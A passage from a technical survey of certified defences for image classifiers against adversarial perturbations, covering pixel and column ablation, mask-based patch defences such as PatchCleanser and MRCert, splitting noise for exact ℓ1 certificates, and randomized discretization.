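Hiding pixels needs more votes than replacing them. If a copy shows an altered pixel, anyone who knows both images can tell with certainty whether it came from the clean or the attacked one, and the worst-case classifier can use that. With replacement, the same value could also have arisen by chance.

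Hiding pixels helps the base classifier get more votes right. Levine and Feizi illustrate this for a colour photograph and a threshold of 0.596 for one altered entry. Replacement meets that threshold when it keeps 10 per cent of the entries, and hiding when it keeps 9.6 per cent. Each copy then carries about 50,600 bits of information about the original under replacement and about 116,200 under hiding. These numbers are only illustrative because the calculation assumes that all images are equally likely, which is not true of real photographs. In the experiments, hiding gave a median certified radius of 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 pixels on ImageNet, compared with 4 pixels and a single colour entry for Lee and colleagues.

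The number of pixels kept, k, trades accuracy against robustness. On MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels, keeping 5 gave an accuracy of only 32 per cent. Keeping 45 gave 96.7 per cent and the largest median radius, 8 pixels. Keeping 100 raised the accuracy to 98.8 per cent, but the median radius fell to 4 because at that setting even a unanimous vote cannot certify a radius above 5.

Levine and Feizi also attacked the 45-pixel classifier, using a method that needs only its outputs. The median attack had to alter 31 pixels, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence. They counted an abstention as a success for the attacker, but they tested only 275 images, and a stronger attack might need fewer pixels. The true median lies between the certified 8 pixels and the 31 this attack needed.

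### From scattered pixels to a sticker

The ℓ0 attacker may alter pixels anywhere in the image, whereas a sticker on a stop sign covers one connected region. The sticker is an example of a patch attack, in which the attacker chooses the position and content of an m × m square of pixels.

Because a patch contains many pixels, scattered ablation will almost always show at least one of them. In a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, a 5 × 5 patch alters 25 of the 1,024 pixels. If the defender keeps 128 pixels at random, about 97 per cent of the ablated copies show part of the patch, so no certificate is possible.

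*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) keeps neighbouring pixels together instead. Each copy shows one square block or one column of the image, wrapping around at the edge. A column four pixels wide also contains 128 pixels, but a 5 × 5 patch touches only 8 of the 32 possible columns, or 25 per cent. In general, a patch of width m touches m + s − 1 columns of width s, and (m + s − 1)² blocks of side s.

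There are only 32 columns, so the defender classifies all of them and counts the votes exactly. Suppose 23 columns vote for the correct class, 5 for the strongest rival and 4 for other classes. At worst, the patch can move 8 votes from the correct class to the rival, which leaves the count at 15 to 13 and the prediction unchanged. The prediction is certified whenever the lead is more than twice the number of columns that a patch can touch.

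Under the majority rule used with sampling, the correct class would need more than 24 of the 32 votes, and this image would fail. An exact count has no error margins, so comparing the top class with the runner-up does not weaken the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, derandomizing the vote raised certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in validation. It also took only 32 runs of the network per image, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for random ablation.

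Exact counting also lets the network abstain on a column. Many columns of an MNIST digit are entirely black, and a network that must choose a digit for each one adds arbitrary votes. Levine and Feizi let the network vote for every class whose score passes a threshold, which may be none or several. This raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.2 to 53.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, where every strip of a photograph contains some information, the gain was less than one percentage point.

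On the CIFAR-10 test images, column ablation reached 57.6 per cent certified accuracy and 83.8 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 30.3 and 47.8 per cent for the earlier certified defence, which computed ranges of possible values through the network. On MNIST, the earlier defence had higher certified accuracy, at 60.4 per cent against 52.4 per cent. Column ablation also certified 13.9 per cent of ImageNet pictures against 42 × 42 patches, with a clean accuracy of 44.6 per cent, while the earlier defence had no ImageNet result.

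The certificate does not cover attacks that slightly change the whole image, because they affect every column. Levine and Feizi tested such an attack on CIFAR-10, and their classifier was somewhat less accurate under it than an undefended one.

### Why vision transformers suit hidden pixels

The base classifier must recognize the object in an ImageNet photograph from one column, which contains a small part of the scene. Levine and Feizi used convolutional networks, which are poorly suited to this. Each layer combines values from a small neighbourhood, so information spreads slowly through the picture, and the network does most of its computation on blank areas.

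A vision transformer cuts the picture into square tiles, turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token, and adds the tile's position. Its attention layers let every token draw on every other token directly. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) deleted the tokens of tiles that are wholly hidden. The remaining tokens still carry their positions, so the accuracy barely changes. With 16-pixel tiles, a 224 × 224 photograph has 196 tokens, and a visible column 19 pixels wide usually touches only 28 of them. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, and the computation for the other layers grows in proportion to it.

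With replacement noise, no tokens can be skipped as empty, because every tile contains some random values and a few true ones. Ablation that leaves scattered pixels visible has the same problem. When 1,000 of 50,176 pixels are visible, a 16 × 16 tile contains about five of them on average, and fewer than 1% of tiles are completely hidden.

Salman and colleagues kept the 19-pixel columns and changed only the network. Against 32 × 32 patches, which cover 2 per cent of the picture, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 18.3 per cent with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to 31.6 per cent with a transformer of similar size. A larger transformer, ViT-B, reached 38.3 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 69.3 per cent. Widening the columns to 37 pixels at test time raised its clean accuracy to 73.2 per cent and lowered its certified accuracy only slightly, to 38.2 per cent. An undefended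 ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.1 per cent.

The transformers were also faster. The smoothed ResNet-50 took 149.5 seconds to classify 1,024 images, while the transformer of similar size took 14. ViT-B took 31.5 seconds with all 224 columns. Using only every tenth starting position cut that to 3.2 seconds but lowered certified accuracy by 1.4 points, to 36.9 per cent. An undefended ResNet-50 takes 0.67 seconds.

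### Hiding the patch instead of the picture

Column ablation lowers clean accuracy because it hides nearly all of the image. If the attacker has only one patch, the defender can instead hide a small square, large enough to cover the patch, and show the rest. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so it tries a set of masks placed so that every possible patch lies completely inside at least one of them. Like derandomized ablation, this method uses no randomness and evaluates every hidden region in a finite set.

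Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced the best-known version, PatchCleanser, in 2022. It works with any image classifier and uses two rounds of masks:

1. Apply each mask on its own and record the predictions. If they all agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority's and combine it with every mask in the set. If all of these two-mask predictions match its own, return its label.
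3. If no such mask passes, return the majority label.

An image is certified if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. If the image is attacked, one of the masks covers the patch. The masked image is then the same as the masked clean one, so the prediction is correct and stays correct under any second mask. A mask that misses the patch may lead to a wrong label, but adding the covering mask hides the patch and restores the correct label, so the defender rejects the wrong one in the second round. The procedure therefore ends with the correct label, whichever label has the majority in the first round.

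The certificate needs every pair of masks to leave enough of the object visible, which is not possible in some tasks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs with 36 masks, which give 666 combinations. With normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of the signs. A mask over the centre hides the digits, so the speed limits 30, 50 and 80 look alike, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs was certified. Training on pictures covered by pairs of the same masks raised the certified share to between 53.5 and 60 per cent. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) had already used a related idea, training on the masks that cause the largest errors. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to pictures with several correct labels.

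The number of network runs in double masking grows with the square of the number of masks. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose a single round instead, with masks arranged so that each possible patch lies inside at least k of them. If the predictions disagree and some class appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the majority class. For ViT on ImageNet with 2 per cent patches, they report a certified accuracy of 75.5 per cent, against 62.1 per cent for PatchCleanser.

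The proofs in the CertMask paper show only that the masks cover every patch k times, not that the voting rule then returns the correct label, and it is easy to construct a case where it fails. Suppose there are 36 masks, k is 6, and the six masks that cover the patch give the correct label. If the patch makes the other 30 agree on a wrong label, the correct label appears exactly six times and wins. If the patch fools only 29 of them, the correct label appears seven times, no label appears exactly six times, and the majority rule returns the wrong label. PatchCleanser's second round is designed to rule out such cases. Until someone proves that CertMask's check on the clean image also rules them out, its certified accuracies are not comparable with the others.

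### When the picture already carries a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean image and its correct label, and a deployed system may have neither. The defender can instead take the network's prediction on the unmasked image and check whether it stays the same under every pair of masks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this check always fails when a patch has changed the network's prediction on an image that was certified when clean, because masking the patch restores the original label. PatchCleanser may still return the correct label for such an image, but cannot certify it.

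Column ablation does not have this problem. The clean picture differs from the attacked one only inside the patch, so each is a patched version of the other. If the winning class has a large enough lead in votes on the attacked picture, no patch of that size can change the answer, so the clean picture must get the same answer. The drawback is lower clean accuracy, because the classifier sees only strips.

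MRCert gets a similar guarantee by using more masks. If the prediction under every pair of masks matches the unmasked prediction, MRCert returns that prediction. Otherwise, it looks for a mask whose prediction stays the same under any two further masks, which indicates that the first mask covers a single patch. Certification requires one more mask, for a total of three if the picture passes the first check and four if it appears to carry a patch. If a clean image keeps its correct label under every combination of four masks, MRCert will correctly label and certify every patched version of it. This assumes that the input is a clean picture with at most one patch of the expected size.

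Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 16 × 16 patches. Of the pictures where the patch fooled the undefended network, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1 per cent. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none, as the proof implies. With 32 × 32 patches, the figures were 24.8 per cent for MRCert and zero for PatchCURE.

The extra masks lower certified accuracy on clean pictures. The table sets the ImageNet results side by side.

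| Defence | Patch | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column ablation, Levine and Feizi | 42 × 42 | 44.6 | 13.9 |
| Column ablation with ViT-B, Salman and colleagues | 32 × 32 | 69.3 | 38.3 |
| PatchCleanser with ViT, as measured by Lyu and colleagues | 2% of pixels | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| PatchCURE, as measured by Zhou and colleagues | 32 × 32 | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| MRCert | 32 × 32 | 81.3 | 39.5 |
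| PatchCURE | 16 × 16 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| MRCert | 16 × 16 | 81.3 | 57.8 |
| CertMask with ViT (voting rule unproven) | 2% of pixels | 84.5 | 75.5 |

The rows come from different networks and training recipes, so small gaps between them mean little. However, clean accuracy differs between strips and masks by 10 points or more in every comparison. At 32 × 32, MRCert certifies about as many pictures as the transformer with columns, and its clean accuracy is 12 points higher.

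The masking defences depend more on knowing the patch size than column ablation does, because their guarantee fails if no mask covers the whole patch. Column ablation needs the size only when it checks the lead, and Levine and Feizi found that the best column width hardly changed with patch size, so one trained network can serve for many sizes. Defending against more than one patch is also difficult. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor a recent smoothing defence could certify any 224 × 224 picture against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels.

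## Can random rounding remove the need for random sampling?

Column ablation gives an exact vote because a picture has only a few dozen or a few hundred columns. It works against a patch, but not against an ℓ1 attacker, who can change every entry, and so every column, as long as the total size of the changes stays within a fixed limit. Random rounding, which was developed from a defence that uses continuous noise, gives an exact vote against this attacker too.

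### Uniform noise and its ℓ1 bound

That defence is uniform additive noise. Lee and colleagues showed that with independent noise between −λ and λ on every entry and a top-class probability p, its ℓ1 radius is λ(2p − 1). The noisy copies of the clean image fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, and the copies of the attacked image fill an equal cube shifted by the attacker's change. The two votes can differ only because of copies outside the overlap.

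Suppose λ = 1 and the attacker changes one entry by 0.3 and another by 0.4. The original and shifted cubes overlap along 85 per cent of their length in the first direction and 80 per cent in the second, so they share 68 per cent of their volume. The attack can therefore change the probability of any class by at most 32 percentage points. Adding the 15 and 20 per cent lost in the two directions gives a simpler but slightly looser bound of 35 points. In general, a change of ℓ1 size r shifts the probability of any class by at most r/(2λ). The attacker can both lower the top class and raise the runner-up by that amount, so the prediction cannot change as long as r is below λ times the gap between their original probabilities.

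Gaussian noise also protects against ℓ1 changes, because the ℓ2 size of a change is never larger than its ℓ1 size. Uniform noise with λ = 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.58. If 80 per cent of the noisy copies are classified as the top class, uniform noise gives a radius of 0.6, and Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gives 0.49. At 99 per cent, Gaussian noise gives the larger radius, 1.34 compared with 0.98. The uniform radius cannot exceed λ, which is why Lee and colleagues called it inadequate.

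Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, credit Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) with the best earlier ℓ1 certificates, which used uniform noise, and with a theoretical argument for cube-shaped noise. Yang and colleagues estimated the vote on each image from 100,000 noisy copies.

### Cutting the range at a random point

Splitting noise replaces the addition with rounding. When λ is at least 0.5, the defender treats each entry as follows:

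1. Draw a cut s uniformly between 0 and 2λ.
2. If s is below 1, it divides the range from 0 to 1 into two parts. Replace the entry with the centre of the part it falls in, which is s/2 for the lower part and (1 + s)/2 for the upper part.
3. If s is 1 or more, the cut misses the range. Replace the entry with 0.5, whatever its value was.

With λ = 1, half of all cuts fall outside the interval from 0 to 1, so an entry of 0.3 becomes exactly 0.5 with probability 0.5. It falls in the lower part with probability 0.35, when the cut is between 0.3 and 1, and in the upper part with probability 0.15, when the cut is below 0.3.

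Suppose an attacker raises this entry from 0.3 to 0.5. If the cut is below 0.3, both values are rounded to the centre of the upper part. If it is above 0.5 but within the range, both are rounded to the centre of the lower part. If it misses the range, both become 0.5. The output changes only if the cut lands between the two values, which has a probability of 0.2/2 = 0.1. For a change of size δ, the probability that the output changes is at most δ/(2λ).

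The rest of the proof is a union bound, meaning that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that at least one entry's output changes is therefore at most the ℓ1 size of the attack divided by 2λ. When no entry's output changes, the base classifier receives the same input from the attacked image as from the clean one and returns the same label. So the probability of each class can change by at most r/(2λ), the same bound as for uniform noise. The proof requires no assumptions about the network.

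### Why the cuts may depend on each other

The union bound holds however the events are related. If two altered entries each have a 0.1 chance of a changed output, the probability that at least one output changes is 0.19 when the cuts are independent, 0.1 when both outputs always change on the same draws, and 0.2 when they never change on the same draw. The bound of 0.2 holds in every case, so the proof requires only that each entry's cut, taken alone, be uniform between 0 and 2λ.

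Uniform additive noise does not allow this freedom, as a counterexample by Levine and Feizi shows. Suppose an image has two pixels, 0.8 and 0.2, and λ is 0.5. The defender adds the same random number to both pixels, and the base classifier returns y if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The attacker changes the pixels to 0.6 and 0.4, an ℓ1 change of 0.4. The shared noise cancels when the pixels are subtracted, so their difference falls from 0.6 to 0.2 on every draw. The vote for y therefore drops from 100 per cent to zero, while the bound would have allowed a drop of at most 40 percentage points.

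With splitting noise and one shared cut, the first pixel's output changes only if the cut is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the second's only if it is between 0.2 and 0.4. The cut falls in one of these ranges in 40 per cent of draws, consistent with the bound. Shared additive noise preserves the differences between pixels, whereas a rounded pixel shows only which side of the cut its value is on.

### 510 runs in place of 100,000

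Ordinary image files store each entry as one of 256 levels, so the defender needs only cuts halfway between adjacent levels. With λ = 1 there are 510 such cuts, 255 inside the range and 255 above it. If an attacker moves an entry by k levels, exactly k cuts separate the old value from the new one.

Independent cuts for the 150,528 entries of an ImageNet picture would have 510 to the power 150,528 joint outcomes. Levine and Feizi reduce these to 510 by making every cut depend on a single number:

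1. Before using the classifier, choose an arbitrary offset for each entry and keep it fixed from then on. In practice, the defender generates the offsets from a stored random seed and also uses them in training.
2. Take one of the 510 positions as the base cut. Add each entry's offset to it, starting again from 0 whenever the sum passes 2λ, to get that entry's own cut.
3. Round the image with these cuts, run the base classifier and record the label.
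4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every base position and count the votes.

Over the 510 runs, each entry's cut takes every position exactly once, which is the uniform distribution that the proof requires. The guarantee holds even if an attacker knows the offsets, but the offsets must not depend on the image, because an attack could then change the cuts as well as the pixels.

The offsets also prevent blank inputs. If every entry had the same cut, a cut above 1 would turn the whole picture grey. For λ above 1, that would happen in more than half of the runs, so the grey picture's label would win the vote for every image. With varied offsets, each run hides a different selection of entries. The choice of seed matters little, since the best certified accuracies at each radius differed by at most 0.65 percentage points across the three seeds Levine and Feizi tried on CIFAR-10.

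Suppose 378 of the 510 runs vote for the top class, 72 for the runner-up and 60 for other classes. The gap is 306 votes, or 0.6 of the runs, so the certified radius is 0.6, which is 153 grey levels. This follows because moving one entry by one level alters the input in exactly one run. An attack that moves entries by 153 levels in total, whether in one entry or spread over as many as 153, therefore alters at most 153 runs. At worst, all of these switch from the top class to the runner-up and leave a tie at 225 votes each. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the classes. If the top class comes before the runner-up in that order, the certificate covers all 153 levels, and otherwise it covers 152.

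Exact counting removes the one-in-a-thousand risk of a wrong certificate, but the sampling error was already small. If the top class's true share of the vote is 80 per cent, the lower bound from 100,000 samples is about 79.6 per cent, which reduces the certified radius at λ = 1 from 0.6 to 0.592. The larger gain comes from comparing the top class with the runner-up instead of with all the other classes combined. If the top class has 45 per cent of the vote and the runner-up has 20, an exact count certifies a radius of 0.25λ.

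Rounding errors can also make sampling-based certificates false, as Voracek and Hein (2023) show on CIFAR-10 in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. They propose a version of smoothing that assumes only a fair coin. Splitting noise avoids the problem when the defender tries all the cuts, because its proof relies on the network receiving identical inputs.

The number of runs, 2λ × 255, grows in proportion to λ. At the highest noise level that Levine and Feizi tested, λ was about 6.06, which required 3,091 runs. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.41 seconds on average, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise with 100,000 samples.

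### What the base classifier sees

The network can infer something definite about a pixel from its rounded value. An output of 0.2 or 0.7 means that the cut was at 0.4, with the pixel at or below the cut for 0.2 and above it for 0.7. An output of exactly 0.5 means that the cut missed, so it serves the same purpose as the "missing" marker in randomized ablation.

At λ = 0.5, every cut falls between 0 and 1, and splitting noise gives a single pixel the same distribution as uniform noise does, apart from a change of scale. The two schemes differ at larger λ. With uniform noise and λ = 1.5, noisy values range from −1.5 to 2.5. Those between −0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely to come from any pixel value, so they carry no information, and two thirds of all noisy values fall in this interval. Splitting noise also produces an uninformative value two thirds of the time, but that value is always 0.5,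 so the network has to learn to ignore only one number instead of a wide range.

To separate the effects of exact counting and a clearer input, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent cuts and ordinary sampling. At moderate noise levels on CIFAR-10, this version did about as well as uniform noise and worse than the exact version, so the gain came from exact counting. At high noise levels, independent splitting accounted for most of the improvement over uniform noise, so the main benefit was the clearer input. At the lowest noise level, the methods hardly differed.

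A fixed formula can convert a pixel with uniform noise into one with splitting noise, so in principle a network could learn the conversion. Levine and Feizi tested this with three ways of training a second network to clean up the noise first. At high noise levels splitting noise still did better, possibly because uniform noise also makes learning harder for the cleaning network.

### Finer rounding

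For λ below 0.5, a single cut would leave parts of the range too wide, so the defender also cuts at s + 2λ, s + 4λ and so on up to 1. With λ = 0.1 and s = 0.13, the cuts are at 0.13, 0.33, 0.53, 0.73 and 0.93, and a pixel of 0.4 becomes 0.43. A change smaller than the spacing of 0.2 can cross at most one cut, with a chance again equal to its size divided by 2λ. A change of 0.2 or more always crosses a cut, which is consistent with its bound of 100 per cent. The same proof and the same method of trying every cut therefore work for every λ.

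| λ | Runs per image | Entries hidden in an average run | Largest certifiable ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | None | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 255 | None | 0.5 |
| 1 | 510 | 50% | 1 |
| 6.06 | 3,091 | 92% | 6.06 |
| 20 | 10,200 | 97.5% | 20 |

The last column assumes a unanimous vote. For comparison, the main ℓ1 attack experiments in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) allowed a total change of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. A certificate for the ImageNet limit needs λ above 20, so the network would have to recognize pictures with more than 97 per cent of their entries hidden.

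An ℓ1 budget of 20 equals 5,100 grey levels. Attacks usually concentrate it on a few entries, but they can also spread it over many. On an undefended ResNet-50, one attack succeeded on 89 per cent of ImageNet pictures with no limit per entry, and on 85 per cent when Shirian and colleagues limited the change in each entry to 4 levels. At that limit, using the whole budget means changing at least 1,275 entries. An ℓ1 certificate covers both kinds of attack because the proof depends only on the total change.

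The rate of 1/(2λ) is the best possible for splitting noise. For example, a base classifier can look at one entry and return y if its rounded value is above 0.5. When λ is at least 0.5, a black entry never produces y, while a white one does with probability 1/(2λ). However, the radius for a particular image can be smaller than necessary. If all entries share one cut and λ is above 1, the grey picture determines the outcome of every vote, so no attack can change the answer, but the formula still returns a finite radius. The Gaussian radius, by contrast, is always the largest that can be proved from the vote.

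### Using the limits of the pixel range

The bound for uniform noise covers attacks that push entries outside the valid image range of 0 to 1, such as raising one from 0.9 to 1.5. A defender can reject such inputs. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) derives certificates that consider only attacked images within that range, and reports significantly better ℓ1 certificates with the same classifiers and noise.

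The limits can help. For example, with uniform noise at λ = 4 and no limits, an attacker with a total change of 4 could shift one entry by 4, which moves the cube by half its width and can shift the vote by 50 per cent. But no entry of a real image can change by more than 1, so the attacker has to alter at least four entries. In the worst case, the cubes overlap in (7/8)⁴ = 58.6 per cent of their volume, so the vote can shift by only 41.4 per cent. A top class with more than 91.4 per cent of the votes is then certified at a radius of 4, which is impossible under the older formula at this λ.

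This calculation assumes independent noise in every entry, which makes the four shifts partly affect the same noisy copies. With splitting noise and fixed offsets, an attacker can look for four entries whose altered runs do not overlap, and the vote can again shift by 50 per cent. The improvement therefore does not automatically apply to the exact version.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified ℓ1 accuracy of 76.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 at radius 3, compared with 29.2 per cent for uniform noise. It calculates the effect of the noise using a local linear approximation of the network. This makes the result harder to compare with splitting noise, whose guarantee holds for the actual network, however nonlinear it is.

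### Other ways to measure the change

The union bound also works for measures other than ℓ1. If the chance that an entry's output changes is at most some function of the change in its input, the chance that any output in the image changes is at most the sum of that function over all entries. Fractional ℓp sizes are sums of this kind, with each change raised to a power p between 0 and 1 before adding. They lie between counting the altered entries and summing the changes. With p = ½, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.1 and a change of 1 counts as 1.

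A defender can match such a measure by mixing several values of λ. If half the vote comes from runs with λ = 1 and half from runs with λ = 0.1, a change of 0.2 alters the output with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, and a change of 1 alters it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The larger change is five times the size of the smaller one but only about 1.4 times as likely to alter the output. The defender can still try every cut, which takes 510 + 51 = 561 runs. Levine and Feizi left other norms as an open question in 2021 and published an extension to fractional sizes in 2022.

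For ℓ2, the measure that suits Gaussian noise, the exact method certifies only a small radius. Any altered entry changes by at least one level, so the sum of the squared changes is at least as large as the sum of the changes. In the example with a certified total of 153 levels, the certificate therefore covers every attack whose squared changes add up to 153 or less, which gives an ℓ2 radius of √153/255, or about 0.049. With the same standard deviation and an 80 per cent vote, Gaussian noise certifies 0.49, ten times as much.

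A different way of rounding single entries would not close this gap. An ℓ2 attacker can spread a small change over a huge number of entries, so the defender wants a one-level change to almost never alter the output. But black and white are only 255 levels apart, so by the union bound, the chance that they give different outputs is at most 255 times the chance for a one-level change. If the chance for a one-level change is tiny, the network receives the same value for black and white on nearly every draw. Splitting noise already makes the chance for a one-level change as low as this limit allows.

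Gaussian noise avoids the problem because its proof does not require identical inputs. Every noisy copy of an attacked image differs from every noisy copy of the clean one, but the two distributions overlap so much that no classifier can reliably distinguish them. The noise must be independent in every entry to hide a change in any direction, and a single shared random number would leave changes in too many directions exposed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certifiable networks, notes that the resulting classifier has no closed form.

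Some exact ℓ2 methods work only with restricted networks. Levine and Feizi describe one by Kao, Ko and Lu (2020), whose computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. To keep the computation practical, the method applies smoothing to the few values output by the network's first layers, and it requires that those values change only by a limited amount when the input changes. Kao, Ko and Lu did not expect it to scale to ImageNet. Earlier work also computed a smoothed vote exactly for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by the most similar training examples, but as a defence against tampering with the training data.

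The closest equivalent on large images drops the noise and limits how much the whole network's output can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. If every class score has L = 1 in ℓ2 and the top two scores are 5 and 3, an attack needs an ℓ2 size of at least 1 to make them equal. Splitting noise gives an arbitrary network's votes such a constant in ℓ1, while Lipschitz networks have one built into their layers in ℓ2. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) extended Lipschitz networks beyond small images and plain convolutional architectures. The main difficulty was calculating the constant efficiently for the residual blocks of modern architectures. A Lipschitz network certifies an image in a single run, whereas smoothing by sampling takes so long that researchers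 typically test it on only 1 per cent of ImageNet's validation images (*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, 2023). However, the defender can no longer use any network as the base classifier.

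## What changes when Gaussian noise is rounded, or drawn from a grid?

With splitting noise, a defense against ℓ1 changes can compute its vote exactly, but Gaussian noise is still the standard choice against ℓ2 changes. A computer never handles true Gaussian noise. Image files store whole brightness levels and networks calculate with a limited number of digits, so rounding always occurs before the noise reaches the network. A defender can round coarsely on purpose, draw noise that already lies on a grid, or ignore the rounding and hope that the proof still holds.

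### Snapping pixels to a few colours

Yuchen Zhang and Percy Liang chose coarse rounding in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, a defence for networks that are already trained. The colours in a photograph tend to form clusters, so replacing each pixel with the centre of its cluster erases most small changes. A pixel halfway between two clusters is the exception, because a tiny change could push it from one to the other. Adding noise first makes that pixel's cluster random, so the change only shifts the odds. The procedure has four steps:

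1. Pick 100 pixels of the image at random and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to their colours.
2. Choose k of these noisy colours as centres, one at a time, favouring colours far from those already chosen.
3. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of the image.
4. Replace every noisy pixel with the nearest centre and run the network on the result.

Zhang and Liang used two centres for MNIST digits and five for ImageNet photographs.

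Suppose the two centres are black (0) and white (1), and σ is 0.15. A noisy pixel becomes white if it exceeds 0.5. A black pixel has a 0.04 per cent chance of becoming white, which rises to only 0.4 per cent if an attacker raises the pixel by 0.1. If the attacker instead raises a grey pixel from 0.45 to 0.55, its chance of becoming white rises from 37 to 63 per cent.

### Why rounding cannot help the attacker

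Rounding cannot make noisy copies of the clean and attacked images easier to tell apart. Any detector that guesses which image a rounded copy came from works equally well on unrounded copies if they are rounded first. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which holds for any processing step that treats both images in the same way.

Zhang and Liang use the KL divergence to measure how far apart the two distributions of copies are. It is the average, over copies of the clean image, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the replacement proof. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it adds up over pixels that receive independent noise. For Gaussian noise, a change of size δ in one entry contributes δ²/(2σ²).

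With σ = 0.15, changing a pixel by 0.1 contributes 0.222 to the KL divergence before rounding. After rounding to black or white, the black pixel in the example contributes only 0.0025, about a ninetieth as much, while the grey pixel contributes 0.14. Rounding therefore helps most when pixels lie close to a value they can be rounded to.

If the defender fixes the centres in advance, the rounding can be treated as part of the base classifier. The scheme is then ordinary Gaussian smoothing, and the usual ℓ2 radius applies.

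Choosing centres from the image complicates the argument because an attacker who changes the image also changes the centres. Zhang and Liang therefore add noise to the 100 sampled pixels. The centres then depend on the image only through those noisy colours, so the data-processing inequality covers them too, but the bound must include 100 extra pixels. When τ equals σ, the scheme amounts to Gaussian smoothing of an image with 100 additional pixels, and the ℓ2 theorem applies to that slightly larger image.

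### How large a change the bound allows

Zhang and Liang turn the divergence into a guarantee using the margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely other class. If the attack can change the probability of any event by at most T, the margin falls by at most 2T, as with uniform noise. By Pinsker's inequality, T is at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence. The margin therefore falls by at most √(2D), and the vote is safe if D is less than half the squared margin. The margin is at most 1, so no image can be certified unless D is below 0.5.

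The printed condition for a certificate has its inequality reversed. It requires the bound on D to be larger than half the squared margin, but the paper's derivation requires it to be smaller. As printed, the condition would certify the images with the weakest evidence of robustness.

The limit of 0.5 is very low for a large image. A colour picture of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 entries. If σ is 32 on the scale from 0 to 255 and the attacker may change every entry by one level, each entry contributes 1/2,048 and the total is about 131, more than 260 times the limit.

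Zhang and Liang found that rounding cut this bound on ImageNet to about a third, or about 44. The divergence grows roughly with the square of ε, the largest change allowed per entry, so certificates disappear once ε exceeds about 0.1.

| Argument, for σ = 32 | Largest ε it can certify |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of the noise alone | 0.06 |
| KL divergence after rounding | About 0.1 |
| Tight ℓ2 radius, ignoring the rounding | 0.24 |

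The tight ℓ2 radius does better than the divergence bound even though it doesn't account for the rounding. With 100,000 unanimous copies, it is at most 3.81σ, or 122 levels. Changing every entry by ε has an ℓ2 size of 518ε, which reaches 122 at ε = 0.24. Pinsker's inequality makes the divergence bound so weak. For Gaussian noise, the inequality gives a radius of σ times the margin, which is 0.8σ with votes of 0.9 and 0.1. The tight radius for the same votes is 1.28σ.

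None of these ε values is useful for stored images, because an entry in an ordinary image file can't change by less than one level. The ℓ2 certificate covers some real changes, such as a shift of one level in about 14,900 entries, or 5.5 per cent of the picture. Certifying a one-level change in every entry would require a σ of at least 136, more than four times the value Zhang and Liang used.

Lee and colleagues could account exactly for the effect of rounding in the black-and-white case because every pixel had the same two probabilities. In a photograph, pixels lie at different distances from the borders between colours, so the possible noisy copies do not fall into a few groups within which the likelihood ratio is constant.

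Small images are easier to certify. With black and white as fixed centres, σ = 0.15 and ε = 0.1, an all-black 28 × 28 image has a total divergence of 1.9, which is too high to certify. Shrinking the image to 7 × 7 first lowers the total to 0.12, and any margin above 0.49 is then enough. Zhang and Liang shrank MNIST digits this way, keeping the brightest pixel of each small block, which never enlarges an attacker's change. The certified accuracy was then consistently higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack.

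However, the printed settings cannot produce most of these certificates. With 100 sampled pixels and τ = 0.15, the term for the centres alone is 22 at ε = 0.1 and exceeds 0.5 for any ε above 0.015. The MNIST certificates must therefore come from other settings, such as fixed centres. On ImageNet, the same term is only 0.15 at ε = 1.

*Certified adversarial robustness via randomized discretization* (Vijitbenjaronk, 2019) proposes a similar scheme that rounds to a small set of points, and claims that its guarantee depends less on the number of pixels.

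### Results under attack

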